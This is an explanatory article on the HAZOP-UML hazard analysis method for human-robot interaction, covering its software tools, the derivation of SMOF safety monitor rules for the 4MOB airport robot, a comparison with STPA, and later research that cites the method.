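The analysts in all three projects used a spreadsheet with templates and macros. They had to check by hand that the tables still matched the diagrams, which was a burden because the designs kept changing. Do Hoang reports that the scenarios or specifications changed several times. The team could update the tables quickly because each deviation belonged to a particular diagram element, but they still had to find and change the rows by hand.

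LAAS-CNRS began work on software for the method early. The project's wiki, *HAZOP-UML* (Larré, 2016), lists a master's project from 2008 and a first version of the software from 2012. *A UML-based method for risk analysis of human-robot interactions* had already presented a tool in 2010. The prototype in Guiochet's 2016 paper is a plug-in for Eclipse, a programming environment. The analyst uses it to draw use cases and sequence diagrams, then selects a message and picks the applicable deviations from a list. The software compiles the lists of hazards and recommendations and produces a report. Guiochet doesn't mention support for state machines.

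The next plan was to build the tool on Papyrus, a UML editor that also runs in Eclipse. The tool that Larré and colleagues specified in 2017 would have kept the diagrams, the HAZOP tables and both lists consistent with one another. An analyst could right-click on a message to create a row, and the software would offer only the guide words that suited the chosen attribute. Copying a use case would copy its conditions but not their rows, so the analyst would have to examine the copy again. Deleting the last row that referred to a hazard would also delete the hazard. This would keep the list tidy, but an analyst clearing out old rows could lose a hazard by accident. Editing state machines was the last of the eleven priorities.

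Work on the new version was still under way in July 2017, when Larré's *HAZOP-UML* wiki (2017) had pages for developers and notes on Papyrus. LAAS-CNRS now states on the project's website, whose publications page dates from April 2025, that it no longer supports the tool. Anyone who takes up the method today will probably start with a spreadsheet, as the analysts in the three projects did. Guiochet's effort figures still apply because none of them depended on the tool. LAAS-CNRS adds that the method has passed into industry and names the French company STERELA as an example, but it gives no results from there.

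## Using the hazard list and choosing between methods

Engineers can deal with some hazards by changing the design and with others through operating rules. For hazards that can still arise while the robot is working, the group at LAAS-CNRS developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), which turns entries in the hazard list into rules for a safety monitor, a simple mechanism separate from the robot's main control software. The monitor watches a few measurements and intervenes when the robot gets close to a dangerous state, for example by applying the brakes. The group derived such rules for an assistive walking robot in *Elicitation of Executable Safety Rules for Critical Autonomous Systems*, and later for an airport robot and a factory robot.

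### From a hazard to a rule on the robot

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis that Guiochet co-supervised, works through the whole process for 4MOB, a four-wheeled robot from STERELA. It measures the brightness of airport runway lights, a job people otherwise do in the middle of the night. A light sensor on its side passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. The operator supervises with a tablet from the end of the runway and can't see the robot.

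One of the hazards is that the robot enters a prohibited part of the airfield. It becomes a rule in six steps:

1. **Find the hazard.** In one sequence diagram, the operator sends the robot a message to load a map. The guide word "other than" gives the wrong map, which could lead the robot to plan a route through a prohibited zone. The table rates this as high severity and recommends monitoring the distance to the zone.
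2. **Write a safety invariant.** This is a condition that must always hold for the robot to be safe, and SMOF needs it as a formula over quantities that the monitor can measure. Here, the distance to the zone must never fall below a set minimum. Any state that breaks the invariant is "catastrophic", and SMOF treats it as irreversible.
3. **Add a margin.** A second, larger distance marks the start of the warning states, from which the robot could reach a catastrophic state in one step. The margin has to allow for the monitor's reaction time and the robot's braking distance.
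4. **List the possible interventions.** The only one available here was a full stop. It works only if the monitor triggers it as soon as the robot enters the margin, because later there may not be enough room to stop.
5. **Search for rules.** A program tries out interventions in each warning state. It tests the results with a model checker, which is software that examines every state a model can reach.
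6. **Check the rules together.** Rules for different invariants could conflict, for example by telling the robot to brake and accelerate at once.

The rules must be both safe and permissive. Safety means that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state, written AG(¬cata) in the model checker's logic. Permissiveness means that the robot can still do its job, which rules out a monitor that meets the safety requirement by never releasing the brakes. By default, SMOF requires every non-catastrophic state *s* to stay reachable from every state the robot can reach, written AG(EF(*s*)).

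The prohibited-zone rule failed this default test because the robot can't drive away once the monitor has stopped it near the zone. Masson therefore used a weaker requirement, EF(*s*), under which each state only has to be reachable from the starting state. The resulting rule stops the robot whenever it enters the margin, and a person then has to move it before it can restart.

LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* lists five invariants from the analysis. Masson's thesis has four, with some differences in wording.

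| Invariant listed by LAAS-CNRS | Treatment in Masson's thesis |
|---|---|
| The robot must not exceed a certain velocity | Brake when the speed enters the margin below the limit |
| The robot must not enter a prohibited zone | Stop when the robot enters the margin around the zone |
| The robot must not travel a long distance if communication with the operator is broken | Stop as soon as communication fails |
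| The robot must not collide with an obstacle | Stop near a high obstacle, and restrict turns towards a low one |
| The robot must not fall | No monitor rule; an operating rule covers falls during loading and unloading |

The communication rule replaced a riskier plan, in which the robot would drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The analysis showed that STERELA would have to certify the navigation, battery, sensors and actuators for that task. Masson proposed instead that the robot reliably report its position so that the operator can fetch it. This only works while the robot can communicate, so the robot must stop when it loses communication.

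Collisions were much harder to handle, because the lamps are obstacles too and the robot has to get close to them. The two laser scanners on its base could not distinguish a lamp from a person. The solution needed a third scanner on the sensor support and a new intervention that restricts turns towards the lamps. Even then, the realistic model had 94 warning states and the search program found no rules for it. Masson wrote the rules by hand, using a simpler model as a guide, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive.

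The group had earlier used SMOF on the KUKA mobile manipulator from SAPHARI. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) report in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* that the robot's HAZOP-UML tables had 100 lines with a non-zero severity, which led to 13 invariants. According to Masson, the monitor could handle seven of them. In one line, the robot plans an arm movement without keeping the box level, and parts fall on a worker. The matching invariant is that the robot must not tilt a box beyond a set angle.

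At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating. No safe rule existed, because the robot could still pick up a box with its gripper already tilted. One solution was to apply the invariant only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner considered a fall from a low height there less dangerous. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which kept the original requirement but meant adding another reliable function to the robot.

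The STERELA analysis covered 1,623 deviations, of which 226 received an interpretation and 97 had a severity above zero. These led to ten hazards, of which the monitor addressed only four. Addressing five others depended on operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will inspect, and addressing the last depended on the robot's mechanical structure. Masson also notes that no defined method exists for turning a hazard into an invariant. The search for the monitor's rules is largely automatic, but an expert has to decide what they should protect against.

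### A safety argument for MIRAS

The MIRAS team based a safety case on its HAZOP-UML results. *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* presents it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that starts with a claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. According to *Human-robot interactions*, HAZOP-UML supplies the possible harms, their causes and their severity. For example, one of the smaller claims could be that a low battery won't make the patient fall, with the worst-case power calculation as evidence. The analyst's hypotheses could appear as assumptions for a reviewer to question. The diagram makes the reasoning easier to check, but the argument won't cover any hazard missing from the list.

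### Transfer to industry

The abstract of Guiochet's 2016 paper states that robot manufacturers now apply HAZOP-UML, but the rest of the paper supports a weaker claim. The manufacturers it names were partners in research projects, and people recruited by LAAS-CNRS did the analyses. The conclusion lists "complete transfer to industry" as future work that had begun in CPSE Labs, a European project that ran from 2015 to 2018. LAAS-CNRS's *What is HAZOP-UML?* mentions use in industrial contexts but doesn't name a company.

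The best evidence that industry has taken up the method comes from STERELA, whose 4MOB robot was a case study in CPSE Labs. The company extended its own requirements software to generate some of the UML diagrams and HAZOP tables, which suggests that it expected to use the method again. Two of its staff also co-wrote *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* with the LAAS-CNRS researchers. But 4MOB was a prototype, and Masson presents the hazard analysis as her group's work. So there is good evidence that one company adopted parts of the method with its inventors' help, but not that manufacturers use it on their own.

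### HAZOP-UML or STPA

The main alternative for a robot that works with people is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

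- gives the command, or fails to give it;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

The analyst then looks for reasons why this might happen and writes safety requirements to prevent it.

Guiochet describes STPA as very close to his own work, but prefers HAZOP-UML because STPA doesn't model scenarios, and it represents users as controllers, which he finds unclear for human–robot interaction. STPA also concentrates on chains of causes and consequences, while he wants to find only the hazards and hazardous situations.

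The objection about users makes sense for a robot like MIRAS. A patient who pushes on the handles is commanding the robot but also leaning on it for support while it lifts them. A sequence diagram shows when in the movement the patient lets go, which largely determines whether they fall. A control diagram doesn't show this, but it doesn't limit the analyst to scenarios that somebody thought to draw.

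Another difference is that STPA requires a list of hazards at the start, whereas HAZOP-UML produces one at the end. Participants in the MIRAS workshop did not think of the robot getting in the way of medical staff, so an STPA analysis based on their list would have begun without that hazard, though the analyst might still have noticed it later.

Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023) argue for STPA in *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*. They cite HAZOP-UML among earlier work on robots, then argue that HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees describe a system as a set of almost independent parts. In their view, these techniques can't adequately represent indirect interactions, or the conditions that cause bad behaviour when no component has failed. They applied STPA to two mobile robots that carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory where people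 also work. The main problems they found concerned control, communication, power and sensor data.

Their criticism is only partly fair to HAZOP-UML. Guiochet treats the robot as a whole, and many of his deviations involve no broken component. But his diagrams leave out the robot's internal software, so they give the analyst little help in explaining why the robot might act wrongly. The battery row in the MIRAS table, for example, gives only broad causes, such as a software failure. An STPA analyst would also ask what information the controller had about the battery and why it was wrong, which engineers need to know to correct the software.

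The published evidence doesn't settle the choice between HAZOP-UML and STPA. Bensaci and colleagues cite a comparison in which STPA found causes that fault trees missed, but they cite no comparison with HAZOP-UML. They also point out that STPA can't quantify risk, so they had to add stochastic Petri nets, which model sequences of events with random delays, to estimate how often collisions would occur. HAZOP-UML would need a similar addition.

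Nobody appears to have published a test of HAZOP-UML and STPA on the same robot. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* concerns automatic emergency braking in vehicles, which is a poor substitute for a task that a person and a robot carry out together. For now, HAZOP-UML seems the better choice for a team that has a description of the task and wants to know what could happen to the people involved. STPA seems better for a team that already knows the main hazards and needs to find how software, sensors and operators could cause them. A team with enough time could start STPA from the HAZOP-UML hazard list.

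### What later researchers did with the method

Researchers outside LAAS-CNRS have mostly cited HAZOP-UML without using it. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) come closest to using it, in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Their robot, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients who can't hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives to describe the procedure in a UML activity diagram, a flow chart of steps and decisions. The paper cites Guiochet to support using such diagrams for hazard analysis.

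For the analysis itself, though, they used STPA for interactions with users and SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) for each step and decision in the diagram. SHARD adapts HAZOP and has only five guide words: "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". One row of the SHARD analysis is close to what a HAZOP-UML analyst could have written. In that row, "early" means that the robot estimates the patient's posture while the patient is still moving, and the recommendation is to wait for a stable reading.

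Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of the robot's state, not from component failures. This supports Guiochet's decision to start from deviations. However, Stefanakos and colleagues chose an activity diagram, which has no lifelines to prompt analysts to ask what happens if a message comes from, or goes to, the wrong person. This is a disadvantage because both the patient and the radiographer can give MammoBot commands.

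In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) cite HAZOP-UML as one of several methods that rely on human reasoning and abstract models. They object that such models leave out details like the position of a safety fence, the force of a collision or the time a robot takes to stop. The objection applies to HAZOP-UML, whose diagrams show who does what and when but contain no geometry.

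One proposed method places a virtual person in a simulation of the workplace. The virtual person can combine six ways of walking with six upper-body movements, and a search algorithm favors behavior that puts the person in danger. A situation counts as unsafe if the person touches the robot while the robot is moving fast enough to exceed the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The researchers ran the search ten times on each of six simulated workplaces, all with a deliberate safety flaw. The search missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, compared with seven for a random search.

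Huck and colleagues state that their approach can't replace a thorough hazard analysis, and that a person still has to judge whether each result is realistic. Their approach also looks only for collisions, so it wouldn't find a late alarm or a patient who becomes exhausted. The two approaches could work well together, with analysts using HAZOP-UML to find situations to simulate. Guiochet proposed something similar in 2016, when he suggested using his results to define virtual worlds for testing mobile robots.

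In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) extend guide words to ethical hazards. They use seven guide words, including "more", "opposite" and "never", to consider what would happen if a robot's function or appearance differed from what its user expects. In their trial, a home robot called Ari offers to set up a video call when it detects that the user may be lonely. Under "more", they suggested that repeated offers could make users doubt their own feelings. This was one of two hazards they identified that were missing from BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics.

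The only participants in the trial were the paper's five authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results. They cite Guiochet's paper as an example of HAZOP in robot safety but use no UML, so EHAZOP is better described as a related method than as an extension of HAZOP-UML. In 2025, Menon and several of the same colleagues followed EHAZOP with X-HAZOP, which Stefanakos and colleagues describe as a set of scenario-based participatory techniques for concerns such as autonomy, dignity and bias.

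No group independent of LAAS-CNRS appears to have published a HAZOP-UML analysis of its own robot, so the figures on how well the method works still come from the laboratory that developed it.

### Language models and expert judgement

Language models could eventually do some of the work, but research on this has mostly concerned other kinds of hazard analysis. *SAFARI* (2026) is a benchmark for the analysis that the car industry carries out under the standard ISO 26262. It describes most earlier studies of language models in this area as case studies or work on particular systems, and notes that the central risk ratings still depend on expert judgement despite research on improving these analyses. The benchmark uses real industrial analyses to test whether models can formulate hazardous events and rate their risk. Formulating events is closer to what HAZOP-UML requires, because the analyst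 has to decide which table entries to call hazards and how broadly to describe them. A high score would be only indirect evidence that a model could make those decisions for a robot that helps a patient out of a chair.
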